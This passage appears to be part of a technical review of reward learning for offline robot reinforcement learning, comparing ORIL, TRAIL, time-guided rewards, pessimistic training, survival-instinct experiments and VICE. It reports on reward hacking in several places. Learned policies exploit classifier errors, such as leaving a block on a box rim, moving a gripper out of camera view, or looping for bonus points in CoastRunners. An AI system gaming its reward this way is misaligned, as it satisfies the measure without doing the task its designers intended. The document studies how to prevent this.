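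In the original experiments, where the reward was refitted and the policy was free to act, TRAIL reached expert-level performance on four simulated tasks: lifting a block, stacking blocks, stacking a toy banana and inserting a block. Behaviour cloning partly solved only the lifting task. TRAIL's discriminator also gave similar scores to the demonstrations it had trained on and to 25 new ones. With two irrelevant blocks on the table, TRAIL had a return of about 180, compared with about 30 for the improved version of GAIL. Without data augmentation, however, TRAIL's return on this task fell to about 10, so the constraint alone was not enough.

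Using anywhere from 1 to 20 early frames worked well on the two tasks that Żołna and colleagues examined. Performance gradually fell beyond that, probably because later frames start to show the task. Recordings of random movement worked about as well as early frames. But engineers must know of some frames that contain no information about the task, and the constraint only covers clues that are visible in those frames. If a technician's hand enters the picture at the end of every demonstration to collect the block, the first ten frames will not show it.

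### ORIL's results

The main experiments used a simulated Jaco arm with four tasks: putting a block in a box, inserting a block, sliding a block, and stacking a toy banana. Each dataset had 8,000 episodes, of which 161, 189, 189 and 298 respectively served as demonstrations. The policies received camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. Żołna and colleagues trained every policy three times and averaged its return over the second half of training. The table gives returns out of a possible 400.

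| Training method | Box | Insertion | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all recordings | 158 | 146 | 103 | 210 |
| Cloning demonstrations only | 180 | 139 | 181 | 129 |
| CRR, flat rewards of 1 and 0 | 302 | 100 | 58 | 208 |
| CRR, augmentation and split only | 303 | 241 | 173 | 232 |
| CRR, with TRAIL added | 295 | 266 | 224 | 178 |
| CRR, with PU learning added (standard ORIL) | 305 | 260 | 214 | 257 |
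| CRR, true rewards | 325 | 302 | 312 | 300 |

The results in the Slide column fit the repair view best. Using augmentation and the split gives three times the return of flat rewards, which stand in for a classifier that has memorised everything. PU learning or TRAIL adds another 40 or 50 points. The recordings and the policy training stay the same, so these gains come from changes to the reward alone.

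The other columns show a less consistent pattern. On Box, flat rewards did as well as any repaired classifier, so the classifier's quality hardly mattered. On Stack banana, adding TRAIL lowered the return from 232 to 178, below both flat rewards and cloning every recording. The three TRAIL runs there varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25. PU learning was the safer choice, but its only clear advantage over TRAIL was on Stack banana, and three runs per method are too few to separate the two on Slide. An engineer could not tell from these results which safeguard to add for a new task.

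The last row measures the shortfall that remains after the repairs, because the policies trained on true rewards used the same recordings and training method. Standard ORIL falls short of them by 6% on Box, 14% on Insertion and Stack banana, and 31% on Slide. A policy can score low without having exploited the learned reward, which may only have ranked the recorded actions less accurately than the true reward did.

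Żołna and colleagues also tested nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the policy reads joint angles and velocities instead of images. ORIL beat both forms of cloning on five tasks, roughly matched cloning on all recordings on three, and did worse on one, inserting a peg. It performed about the same whether the demonstrations included a tenth, a quarter or all of the best episodes, which suggests that a few demonstrations were enough for the classifier to generalise to the unlabelled data.

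More unlabelled data generally helped, but its quality mattered on some tasks. When the researchers doubled the size of four datasets by adding episodes from poor policies, ORIL's return on a walking task barely changed, from 829 to 836, while the return from cloning all recordings fell from 396 to 248. On a humanoid running task, ORIL's return fell 27%, about as much as cloning's, but was still higher.

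The way the researchers built the datasets makes all these results easier to achieve. They used the true rewards to find successful episodes in existing logs, picked some at random as demonstrations, and left all the other episodes unlabelled. Both sets came from the same simulated arm and cameras, without the differences in lighting, equipment or operator that would separate a human's demonstrations from a laboratory's old recordings. The experiments are a fair test of memorisation and hidden successes, but they barely test whether a method ignores irrelevant features. This may be why TRAIL, whose main purpose is to remove such features, had no consistent advantage over PU learning.

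### When success happens within a demonstration

ORIL also labels every frame of a demonstration as positive, including those in which the expert is still reaching for the block, and neither PU learning nor TRAIL fully removes this error. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) proposed *time-guided rewards*, which use the order of events to correct it. The method labels demonstration frames up to a chosen time t₀ as 0 and later ones as 1. Unlabelled frames all get 0, as before. The classifier is trained on these labels with the usual cross-entropy loss and no special regularisation.

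A single t₀ for all demonstrations is crude, because experts solve the task at different times. In the paper's datasets, an episode ends 20 steps after the robot solves the task, or after 400 steps if it never does. Suppose t₀ is 150, and one expert solves the task at step 100 and another at step 250. The first recording ends at step 120, so all its frames get the label 0, including the 20 in which the task is done. The second ends at step 270, so its last 120 frames are labeled positive, although the first 100 of them show an unfinished task.

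Konyushkova and colleagues therefore added a refinement step. They divide the recordings into two parts and train a classifier on each. Each classifier scores the frames in the other part, and these scores replace the original labels for the next round of training. Neither classifier scores frames it has trained on, so it can't repeat labels it has memorised. If most finished frames look alike and most of them have the label 1, the few with the wrong label will tend to get scores closer to 1. The process could also spread an error that both parts share.

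On the same four arm tasks, with 181 to 371 demonstrations each, the refined rewards were among the best methods on every task and in several cases performed nearly as well as the true rewards. Refinement mainly improved the weaker policies and hardly changed the best ones, so the results depended less on the choice of t₀ and other settings. Choosing these settings still required labels, because the researchers selected among reward models by annotating individual frames in 59 to 101 unlabelled episodes per task. They did the same for their version of ORIL.

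They also tested training the classifier on a small number of demonstrations, 16 to 47 per task, in which someone had marked the moment of success. A classifier trained only on these demonstrations was unreliable and sometimes led to worse policies than cloning. When the researchers added the unlabelled trajectories as negative examples, the policies came close to those trained on true rewards, even though some of the added trajectories were successes. Using eight times as many marked demonstrations in the combined method made almost no difference. A broad set of mostly unsuccessful behaviour seems to help the classifier more than extra detail about the expert, as the repair view would predict.

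### A weaker result with a different policy trainer

An independent comparison was less favourable to ORIL. *CEIL* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2023), which introduces another imitation method, tested ORIL on twelve standard datasets of simulated walking and running robots, with 20 expert trajectories for each robot. ORIL's normalised scores added up to 624, compared with 755 for DemoDICE, an offline imitation method, and 1,164 for CEIL. ORIL still beat the flat-reward approach, which scored 387, and had the highest score of any method on two datasets.

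ORIL's results also depended more on the number of demonstrations than the original experiments suggest. With 5, 10, 15 and 20 expert trajectories, its total was 409, 514, 445 and 624, while DemoDICE's stayed between 751 and 769. The drop in ORIL's total from 10 to 15 trajectories suggests that part of the variation is noise.

Liu and colleagues, however, trained ORIL's policies with TD3+BC instead of CRR. TD3+BC seeks high-value actions directly while penalising departures from the recorded ones. The low total could therefore reflect the reward, the policy training or the combination. The choice of trainer can matter this much. Konyushkova and colleagues found that one learned reward gave reasonably good policies on all four arm tasks with CRR but no useful policy on any of them with another algorithm, D4PG. The comparison does show that ORIL's classifier is not good enough to work equally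 well with every offline method.

### States that nobody recorded

The main objection to the repair view is that no treatment of the recordings can label a state that is not in them. All the safeguards change the loss on recorded frames or on slightly altered copies of them. PU learning corrects the weight of unlabelled successes, TRAIL compares early frames, and time-guided rewards relabel parts of demonstrations. None of them limits the score of the block balanced on the rim of the box. Better training may even raise that score, because a classifier that has learned to ignore the lighting, the spare blocks and the exact position of the arm may be more likely to count the block on the rim as another form of success.

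Defenders of the view can answer that the unlabelled data should be broad enough to contain the likely mistakes. Each unlabelled frame serves as a negative example without anyone having to label it, so if an earlier program left the block on the rim, the classifier has already been trained on that state with the label 0. This fits the finding that ORIL improves as unlabelled data grows. Broad data works best for mistakes that existing programs often make, but a policy trained to maximise the score may reach states that no earlier program visited.

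Another answer is to build a reward that is low by default. A *distance-based reward* measures how far a state is from the nearest demonstration state and falls as that distance grows, for example

r(s) = exp( −d(s) / σ )

where d(s) is the distance and σ sets how quickly the reward drops. With σ at 2 centimetres and d measured between block positions, a block resting half a centimetre from a recorded position gets 0.78, while one on the rim, 5 centimetres away, gets 0.08. An unrecorded state no longer receives an arbitrary score. SR-Reward, a method published in 2025, has a similar aim. It bases a state's reward on the states that the expert tends to visit afterwards, and adds artificial negative examples to lower the reward away from the demonstrations.

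This reward can still fail if distance is measured poorly. A robot with only a camera has to compare images, and in the image a block on the rim looks almost the same as one inside the box. If the measured distance is a tenth of σ, the block on the rim gets a reward of 0.90. A low default also penalises unfamiliar ways of succeeding. A block in the corner of the box, 4 centimetres from any recorded resting place, gets only 0.14 although the task is done. The reward therefore loses some of the ability to generalise that made learning it attractive.

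Xu and Denil tested a related idea on rewards fitted to labelled states. They trained a second classifier D to recognise states where the reward model r was reliable, and replaced the reward with

r̂(s) = 1{ D(s) > 0.5 } · r(s)

so any state that D did not recognise earned nothing. The arm that had earned reward by moving its gripper out of the camera's view now lost the reward as soon as the gripper left the picture. On the lifting task, policies did about as well as with true rewards, and on the stacking task they converged to the best possible performance. But D trained on the policy's own behaviour as it changed, with the labelled states as positive examples and the new behaviour as unlabelled ones. The reward model was frozen and the filter was not, so the experiment supports low scores for unfamiliar states without showing that stored data can provide them.

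Engineers can also record the likely mistakes on purpose before freezing the classifier, as in *PAKT* (2026). An operator moved the robot through short sequences and held down a button whenever the part was properly seated, which produced about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative frames per task. The classifier was an existing image network, kept fixed, with a small part on top that learned from these frames. The policy then practised on a real arm, with the frozen classifier supplying the reward. In 100 test attempts on each of four tasks, it succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The tasks included inserting memory modules and inserting a power connector in a data-centre tray.

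This shows that a frozen classifier can avoid being exploited by a policy that acts freely, but several things besides the deliberate near-misses may explain why. The developers credit the near-misses with reducing false positives but report no run without them. An operator also stepped in during practice when the robot went wrong, and half of each training batch came from human demonstrations and corrections. The robot began every attempt already holding the part, within about 2 centimetres of a standard position, and had at most 20 seconds, so it could reach relatively few unfamiliar states. Because a person labelled every frame, the classifier also had much better information than ORIL's, which has to infer failure from unlabelled recordings.

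None of these papers freezes a reward like ORIL's, a classifier trained on demonstrations and unlabelled trajectories, and then lets a policy practise against it. The closest experiment is in the TRAIL paper, where a policy practised with a fixed reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every frame of its own. It reached about half of TRAIL's return on the lifting task and learned nothing when irrelevant blocks were present. But that reward depends only on who produced the frame, so no behaviour could have raised the policy's score. The missing test would be easy to run in ORIL's simulator, which records when the arm has really done the task. Researchers could freeze the reward with each combination of safeguards, let a policy practise, and see whether the learned return keeps rising after true success has stopped improving.

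## The view that the policy should be kept within the data

The learned reward can give a very high score to a block balanced on the rim of the box without causing harm, as long as the policy never leaves the block there. People who hold this view would rather train the policy to stay among recorded states than try to correct every score. The learned reward then only has to rank recorded behaviour sensibly.

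During offline training, a classifier like ORIL's scores only recorded frames. The errors outside the data come from the critic, which estimates future reward. To value a recorded step, the critic has to estimate the reward that would follow from the policy's next action, which may not appear in any recording. If that estimate is too high, the policy shifts towards the action, and no new experience corrects the mistake. This can happen even when the reward is perfect. *Pessimism*, the usual remedy in offline reinforcement learning, keeps the critic's estimates for unrecorded actions low.

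### Penalties for rare actions

The simplest kind of pessimism relies on counting. Let n(s, a) be the number of times the dataset contains action a in state s. The pessimistic value is

Q̂(s, a) = average of [ r + V̂(s′) ] over the recordings of (s, a) − β / √n(s, a)

where V̂(s′) is the pessimistic value of the next state and β sets the strength of the penalty. The square root comes from statistics, since the typical error of an average over n independent samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With a large enough β, Q̂ is very probably an underestimate. An action with n = 0 has no average at all and gets the lowest value the method allows, V_min.

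Suppose β is 20 and the gripper is holding the block above the box. The dataset contains 400 cases of opening the gripper here, with an average value of 273, and one case of throwing the block, with a value of 285. The penalties are 1 and 20, so the pessimistic values are 272 and 265, and the policy opens the gripper. If throwing really is better, the penalty has made the policy perform somewhat worse. With 400 recorded throws and the same average, throwing would have a pessimistic value of 284, and the policy would choose it.

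Counting does not work for camera images, which rarely repeat, so larger systems use other methods. TD3+BC and ORIL's critic-regularised regression keep the policy close to recorded actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the critic's values for actions missing from the data. ATAC and PSPI train the policy against a critic that assigns it the lowest value consistent with the data.

### Training on deliberately wrong rewards

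If pessimism keeps a policy within the data, the reward might matter little. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark collection, that cover three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". They replaced the true rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They then trained five offline algorithms on each version, ten times each, and tested every policy over 50 episodes.

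The hopper's true reward is 1 for every step it stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The negated version therefore penalises staying up and moving forward. The table gives results for ATAC on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, and "replay" data come from the many versions of that policy produced during training.

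| Dataset | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
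| Half-cheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium hopper data, a policy trained on the negated reward, and so to do the opposite of the task, beat both cloning and training on the true reward. It stayed up for 998 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 457 in the recordings. On the random data, where the recorded hopper fell after 22 steps on average, the policy trained on the negated reward stayed up for 959.

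Some of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards comes from how the researchers prepared the data. They deleted the recorded falls from the hopper and walker datasets with wrong rewards, because a policy could otherwise have stayed within the data by falling over. When they deleted the falls but kept the true reward, ATAC's score on the random hopper data rose from 5.6 to 18.8, so the deletion accounts for much of the advantage there. On the medium data, the same change gave 88.1, still a little below the scores with wrong rewards.

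They also tuned one or two settings that control pessimism separately for each dataset and each reward, choosing the values that did best under the true reward. An engineer with only a learned reward could not choose them this way.

The results depended heavily on the algorithm. On the medium walker data, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward but 2.0, 1.2 and 14.5 with the wrong ones. ATAC and PSPI, which are provably pessimistic, did much better with the wrong rewards. The decision transformer, which predicts actions from past behaviour and a target return, scored between 62 and 64 on the medium hopper data with every reward. It has no pessimism to tune, so something else must explain why the reward barely affected its score.

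Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on 15 simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Each dataset had 10 trajectories from a scripted program and 100 from the same program with noise added to its actions. On inserting a peg, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zero reward and 92% with the negated reward, compared with 58% for cloning. On pushing an object, ATAC succeeded 27% of the time with the negated reward and 48% with the true reward, compared with 19% for cloning. Cloning did better than ATAC on some tasks, such as opening a drawer, where it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 72% for ATAC with the true reward and 35% with zero reward.

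The negated reward in these tasks gives a higher total to long failures than to quick successes, because the reward at every step is zero or more. The policies succeeded anyway because the researchers had marked success as a final state in which the robot could remain forever, while failed attempts stopped after 500 steps. Meta-World does not normally mark success this way. Without those markers, all the recordings would have had the same length, and staying within the data would not, in general, have favoured success.

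### Why survival can look like skill

A 5-by-5 grid world illustrates the mechanism. The policy has 20 steps to reach a key. The true reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other move. The dataset contains 100 copies of one perfect route and 400 copies of a route into the lava, where the recording stops. Cloning copies the more common route and gets a return of −1.19. PEVI, an algorithm that uses the count penalty above, gets the best possible return, 0.92, with the true reward and with each of the three wrong ones.

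With the negated reward, touching lava gives a reward of 1 and reaching the key gives −1. But no recording continues from the lava, so the method assigns V_min to that state, and the researchers set V_min below the lowest return the policy could get by going to the key. In the recordings, the only way to last all 20 steps is to go to the key and stay there. The grid has no randomness, so the count penalty was unnecessary, and the low value for unrecorded actions was enough to lead the policy to the key. If the lava recordings had run for the full 20 steps, staying in the lava would have been just as safe, and the negated reward would have favoured it.

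Li and colleagues call this tendency a *survival instinct*, and prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem that nobody wrote into it. Let μ(s, a) be the frequency of a state and action in the data, and let c(s, a) be 1 where μ(s, a) = 0 and 0 elsewhere. If r̃ is the reward used in training and V_f(π) is the expected discounted total of f under policy π, the problem is

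maximise V_r̃(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

Since c is never negative, the constraint forbids the policy from leaving the data at any point in the attempt. Cloning doesn't guarantee this, because a recorded action can lead to a state where the recordings end.

The proof considers every reward that equals r̃ on the data and may differ elsewhere, down to some low limit −R. A pessimistic algorithm must do nearly as well as any well-covered policy under all of these rewards. One of them is r̃ − λc, which subtracts a large penalty λ for each step outside the data. A policy that often leaves the data does badly under that reward, so the algorithm cannot choose it.

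Whether staying inside the data produces good behaviour depends on the recordings. The data have a *positive bias* of 1/ε for a given set of possible training rewards if, for every reward in the set and every δ ≥ 0, every policy that solves the constrained problem to within δ falls short of the best true return by at most ε + O(δ). Recordings of an optimal policy have infinite positive bias for any bounded reward, because following that policy is the only way to stay inside them. Recordings of poor policies can also have positive bias if someone stops each recording when things go wrong, because the long recordings are then the good ones.

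The main theorem combines the two ideas. It requires the following:

- The data cover everything the best policy does, and everything the solution of the constrained problem does, with no part of either too rare in the data.
- The training reward lies between −1 and 1, and the data have a positive bias of 1/ε for the set it belongs to.
- Relaxing the constraint by δ raises the best training return by at most κ(δ), which never exceeds a constant K and shrinks to zero with δ.
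- The algorithm guards against rewards as low as −(K/δ + 2) outside the data.

With high probability, the trained policy π̂ then satisfies

V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂) ≤ ε + O(ι), where ι = δ + κ(δ) + a term that vanishes as the dataset grows

Here r is the true reward and π* is the best policy for it. The discounted probability that π̂ has left the data is at most ι. Halving δ roughly doubles the penalty the algorithm has to guard against. The analysis does not account for the practical difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data.

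The theorem depends mostly on the positive bias. A wrong reward is harmless under the theorem because the definition of positive bias excludes datasets in which that reward could do harm. But the condition is easier to meet for a learned reward than for a negated one, because the set of rewards need only contain those that rank recorded behaviour roughly as the true reward does. Better classifier training can help with that.

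### When the recordings favour the wrong behaviour

Li and colleagues warn that diverse data improve the best policy available with the true reward but can make training more sensitive to a wrong one, because the policy has more ways to stay within the data. The half-cheetah results fit this. Adding expert recordings to the medium data raised ATAC's score with the true reward from 51.2 to 91.5, but left its score with the negated reward at about 41. On the combined data, policies trained with each of the three wrong rewards did worse than cloning. These results are in tension with the finding that ORIL generally improves with more unlabelled trajectories. Those trajectories may improve the classifier while giving the policy more room to exploit its remaining errors.

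The researchers suggest measuring the bias by training on the three wrong rewards. They estimate it by dividing the best achievable return by the amount by which the worst of the three policies falls short of that return. If 100 is the best score, ATAC's results give about 12 for the medium hopper data and 1.7 for the medium-expert half-cheetah data. The calculation requires each policy's true return, so it is more useful to people who design benchmarks than to people who have only a learned reward.

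The bias can also conflict with what the user wants. Li and colleagues point out that even the right reward would not then produce the right behaviour. If operators always stopped recording just before the block went into the box, a pessimistic policy would learn to keep the block in the air. They raise the same concern about social prejudices in recorded decisions, which engineers could not easily remove by relabelling the data with a different reward.

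Removing bad recordings is one way to create a favourable bias deliberately. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated safety tasks by deleting every transition that incurred a safety cost and running ATAC and PSPI unchanged on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on about half of the tasks, and the overall results were comparable to those of specialised safety methods. On the four tasks that involved driving in circles, however, ATAC's costs were 2.8 to 6 times the limit.

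### A control without pessimism

In the ORIL experiments, Żołna and colleagues also applied an off-policy version of GAIL, which can train on stored experience, directly to their offline setting. This version trained the policy with D4PG, which lacks the safeguards of offline reinforcement learning. With a learned reward, the final returns were close to zero. The researchers concluded that an offline algorithm is crucial for training the policy, but they did not report detailed results.

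The comparison supports the view that a learned reward needs a suitable policy trainer, as does Konyushkova and colleagues' failure with D4PG. But that failure doesn't show that the policy exploited the reward, because D4PG's critic could have overestimated the value of actions absent from the recordings and ruined the policy even with perfect rewards. The paper doesn't report results for D4PG with true rewards on these recordings, or the failed policies' return under the learned reward. A high score from the classifier for their behaviour in the simulator would indicate exploitation, while a low score would suggest that the critic was at fault.

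### Benchmarks that hardly test the reward

If a policy can do well with a reward of zero, a good result with a learned reward is weak evidence that the learned reward is accurate. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found this problem in many offline benchmarks. When they replaced all the rewards with zeros or another constant, the resulting policies often did as well as those trained on true rewards, or better. They recommend comparing reward-learning methods on datasets that contain highly varied behaviour or cover several tasks, because the reward mattered in those.

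ORIL's block-in-box task has a similar weakness, since flat rewards of 1 and 0 did about as well there as any trained classifier. Flat rewards still identify the demonstrations, so they are a milder test than all-zero rewards.

Later results show that the reward still matters with some algorithms, even on the standard benchmarks. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, trained policies with TD3+BC on twelve D4RL datasets and one from a 3D game. Their scores with different rewards added up as follows:

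| Reward | Total score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 1,026 |
| Constant | 468 |
| Random, between −1 and 1 | 318 |
| ORIL's classifier | 837 |
| TROFI, learned from ranked trajectories | 1,052 |

TROFI fits a reward function that gives a higher total reward to trajectories a person ranks higher. In these experiments, a program ranked the trajectories by their true returns, which gave the method better information than demonstrations alone.

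Some individual results contradict the survival experiments. On the expert half-cheetah data, TD3+BC scored 11 with a constant reward and 14 with random ones, while ATAC scored above 92 with every wrong reward. The policy update may explain the difference. TD3+BC maximises

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action and λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of the critic's values. Random rewards between −1 and 1 average to zero, so the critic's values are small and λ is large. The formula then amplifies the critic's noise until it competes with the pull towards recorded actions. Sestini and colleagues kept the 2.5 fixed, whereas the survival experiments tuned pessimism for each wrong reward. A policy trained offline is therefore not automatically a policy that stays within the data.

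ORIL's classifier did badly on two of the expert datasets, scoring 32 on the hopper and 19 on the half-cheetah. Sestini and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variation in the recordings, since the classifier cannot separate good behaviour from bad when nearly all of it is good. On the expert hopper data, a constant reward scored 95.

They also found that a reward can help for reasons unrelated to accuracy. On the medium half-cheetah data, TROFI scored 55 and the true reward scored 48. The critic's values correlated with the actual discounted returns at 0.56 under TROFI's reward and 0.14 under the true one. The policy improved when they rescaled the true reward to resemble TROFI's. A learned reward may therefore beat the true one on such a benchmark only because it is easier for the critic to fit.

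### Building caution into the learned reward

Methods usually apply pessimism after fitting the reward. Conservative offline inverse reinforcement learning also applies it while learning the reward. *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) alternates between fitting a cautious critic and fitting a reward to that critic, using only stored data and without training a separate policy.

The first step takes the current reward R and trains a critic Q with two losses. One keeps the critic consistent with the reward, by moving Q(s, a) towards

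R(s, a) + γ V(s′), where V(s′) = log Σₐ′ exp Q(s′, a′)

V is a smooth version of the highest value available in the next state. The other loss is the CQL penalty:

α ( E_s[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) ] − E_(s,a)[ Q(s, a) ] )

Both averages are over the stored data. Suppose a state has three possible actions, and the critic assigns a value of 2 to the recorded action and values of 2 and 5 to the other two. The part in brackets is then 5.1 − 2 = 3.1. If training lowers the 5 to 1, the part in brackets falls to 0.9. An unrecorded action therefore cannot keep a high value unless the penalty is weak.

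The second step updates the reward to make the expert's actions likely under a policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). The critic is fixed during this step, so changing the reward does not immediately affect that likelihood. Park instead moves R(s, a) towards Q(s, a) − γ V(s′), the reward consistent with the critic's current values. The next round trains the critic on the new reward.

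When the procedure converges, the reward fits the critic exactly on the data, so the first loss is zero and only the penalty can still change the critic. If the critic can set each value separately, the penalty stops changing the values of recorded actions when the policy chooses them exactly as often as they appear in the data. The final reward therefore makes the recorded mixture of behaviour look optimal. This is correct if all the recordings come from the expert. With ORIL's kind of dataset, where most trajectories are unlabelled, these losses would make the recorded failures look optimal too.

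Park proves that the procedure converges to a single solution, under strong assumptions. When a change in the reward alters the critic, and the altered critic changes the next reward, that second change in the reward must be smaller than the first. If the reward is linear in its parameters and γ is 0.99, the available bound allows the critic to change by up to 100 times as much as the reward, so the reward update would have to shrink changes more than a hundredfold to guarantee convergence. The proof that the expert is optimal under the final reward also assumes that the demonstrations determine the reward uniquely, which excludes the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described.

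Park reports better results than behaviour cloning and two other imitation methods in tests on simulated robots, some of which used D4RL datasets. Park's policies were trained with the cautious critic, so we can't tell from their success whether the learned reward would be safe without it.

### How far a cautious policy can go

Some people in AI alignment debates have used the survival experiments to argue that offline training is surprisingly stable and robust to misspecified rewards. They attribute most well-known cases of reward hacking to the instability of learning by acting. Their example is a program for the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to drive in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the race.

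Critics object that the restriction that makes the policy safe also limits what it can learn. A pessimistic method assigns a low value to behaviour that is absent from the recordings, however useful it might be. Developers who want new capabilities will therefore choose other methods and will not benefit from the robustness of offline training.

Defenders reply that these policies can go beyond their recordings. The hopper learned to keep hopping even though it usually fell in the data. In a clearer example from Shin and colleagues, the dataset contained short trips by a simulated robot between random points in a maze, and a person compared pairs of recorded segments, favouring anticlockwise movement. Offline training then produced a policy that circled the whole maze without stopping, although no recording contained a full lap.

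In the maze, the policy joined recorded pieces into a new route, but other tasks may need pieces that nobody recorded. A robot that has only put blocks into a box on the table could combine the first half of one attempt with the second half of another. But if someone moves the box to a high shelf that the arm never approached in the recordings, pessimism gives the lowest value to the movements that would complete the task.

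## The view that the reward must be corrected on what the policy does

To put the block on the high shelf, the arm has to pass through states that nobody recorded, and the classifier has to score them. Some researchers accept that a few of those scores will be wrong and plan to correct them as they appear. They run the policy as it trains and retrain the classifier on the states it reaches.

The argument for this view is that only a few of the learned reward's errors matter. In the earlier calculation, about five of 5,000 unseen states outscored the goal. Nothing distinguishes those five in advance, so engineers would have to label nearly all 5,000 to correct them before training the policy. But a policy trained to maximise the score tends to end up in one of the five, so engineers can correct them with far less work by labelling only what the policy does.

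Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, likewise argues that a fixed classifier is safe only if its negative examples cover every part of the space that the robot could visit. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. During training, the arm learned a peculiar movement to which the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0, although the task was not done. None of the negative examples showed that movement.

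### Acting and refitting

*Imitation Learning* (2021), a survey, describes GAIL as a loop:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that it separates those trajectories from the demonstrations more accurately.
3. Adjust the policy to score higher under the new discriminator, then return to step 1.

ORIL takes its negative examples from old recordings. GAIL takes them from the policy itself, so strange behaviour that scores highly in one round becomes a negative example in the next.

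Ho and Ermon arrived at this loop by working out which policy results from running inverse reinforcement learning and then training on the learned reward. They proved that if the choice of reward is unrestricted, the policy reaches each state and takes each action exactly as often as the expert. The reward serves only to make these frequencies match. Exact matching is impractical with a finite number of demonstrations, because the policy would have to avoid every state the demonstrations missed. GAIL therefore uses the discriminator as a looser measure of the difference between the policy's frequencies and the expert's.

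GAIL also limits how much the policy can change in each round, which prevents noisy estimates from disrupting training. The limit probably helps the classifier too, since it has just been trained on states near those the policy now visits. Pessimism also keeps a policy near familiar states, but those states are determined by the recordings, whereas in GAIL they change with the policy.

*Variational inverse control with events* (VICE), by Fu and colleagues, applies the same loop to tasks where engineers have examples of the finished result but no demonstrations of how to reach it. The examples serve as positives and the policy's own states as negatives. They compared VICE with the frozen classifiers described earlier, using 1,000 success examples for the maze, 500 for the crawling robot and 10,000 for the pushing arm. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs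 for each of two versions of the training objective.

| Task | Frozen classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35, 0.37 | 0.20, 0.23 | 0.11, 0.11 |
| Crawling | 2.71, 3.93 | 0.64, 0.62 | 1.61, 1.01 |
| Pushing | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.09, 0.11 | 0.17, 0.17 |

VICE came closer to the goal than the frozen classifier on every task. It also beat the true signal on crawling and pushing, because that signal stays at zero until the robot enters the goal region and so gives no guidance before then. VICE's classifier also has a different mathematical form from the frozen one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of refitting.

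### The block on the rim after one round

Suppose engineers give VICE images of the block in the box as positive examples, and the classifier starts with the scores from the earlier example, 0.91 for the goal and 0.97 for the rim. The policy learns to leave the block on the rim. Each attempt lasts 400 steps, and the block is on the rim for the last 300, so rim frames make up 75% of the new negative examples. No positive example shows the rim, so the classifier's optimal score for it is now 0/(0 + 0.75) = 0, even if the engineers never anticipated the problem. The optimal score for the goal, which is absent from the negatives, rises to 1. Over the last 300 steps, the policy would now earn 0 for keeping the block on the rim and 300 for keeping it in the box.

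The next round can undo this, because once the policy puts the block in the box, its new attempts contain no rim frames. If engineers train the classifier only on the latest attempts, the rim's score goes back to 0/0 and the policy may return to it. Keeping the old attempts prevents this. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a software package for training real robots, describes VICE as adding every state the policy visits to the negatives. With equal numbers of old and new attempts, rim frames and goal frames each make up 37.5% of the negatives. The rim still scores 0, and the goal scores 1/(1 + 0.375) = 0.73.

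These are optimal scores, and a real network may not reach them. The rim and the goal look almost the same to the camera, so lowering the score of one may also lower the score of the other. The correction may also raise the score of a third state. It could therefore take many more rounds than there were errors at the start.

### Errors over a long attempt

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, give a formal argument for letting the policy act. They want to limit the *imitation gap*, J(π_E) − J(π), which is how much less true return the policy π earns than the expert π_E over T steps. The true reward r is unknown. For any function f that assigns penalties to states and actions, let

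U(π, f) = (1/T) ( E_π[ Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E_{π_E}[ Σₜ f(sₜ, aₜ) ] )

U is the extra penalty per step that the policy collects under f compared with the expert. Suppose training finds a policy for which U is at most ε for every f in some large class. If the class contains −r, the imitation gap is at most εT, even though nobody knows which f is −r.

The guarantee depends on refitting the reward. A frozen reward corresponds to a single f, and a policy that does as well as the expert under that f may do very badly under −r. In the loop, the discriminator keeps changing to the f that best separates the current policy from the expert. Computing U also requires running the policy to collect trajectories.

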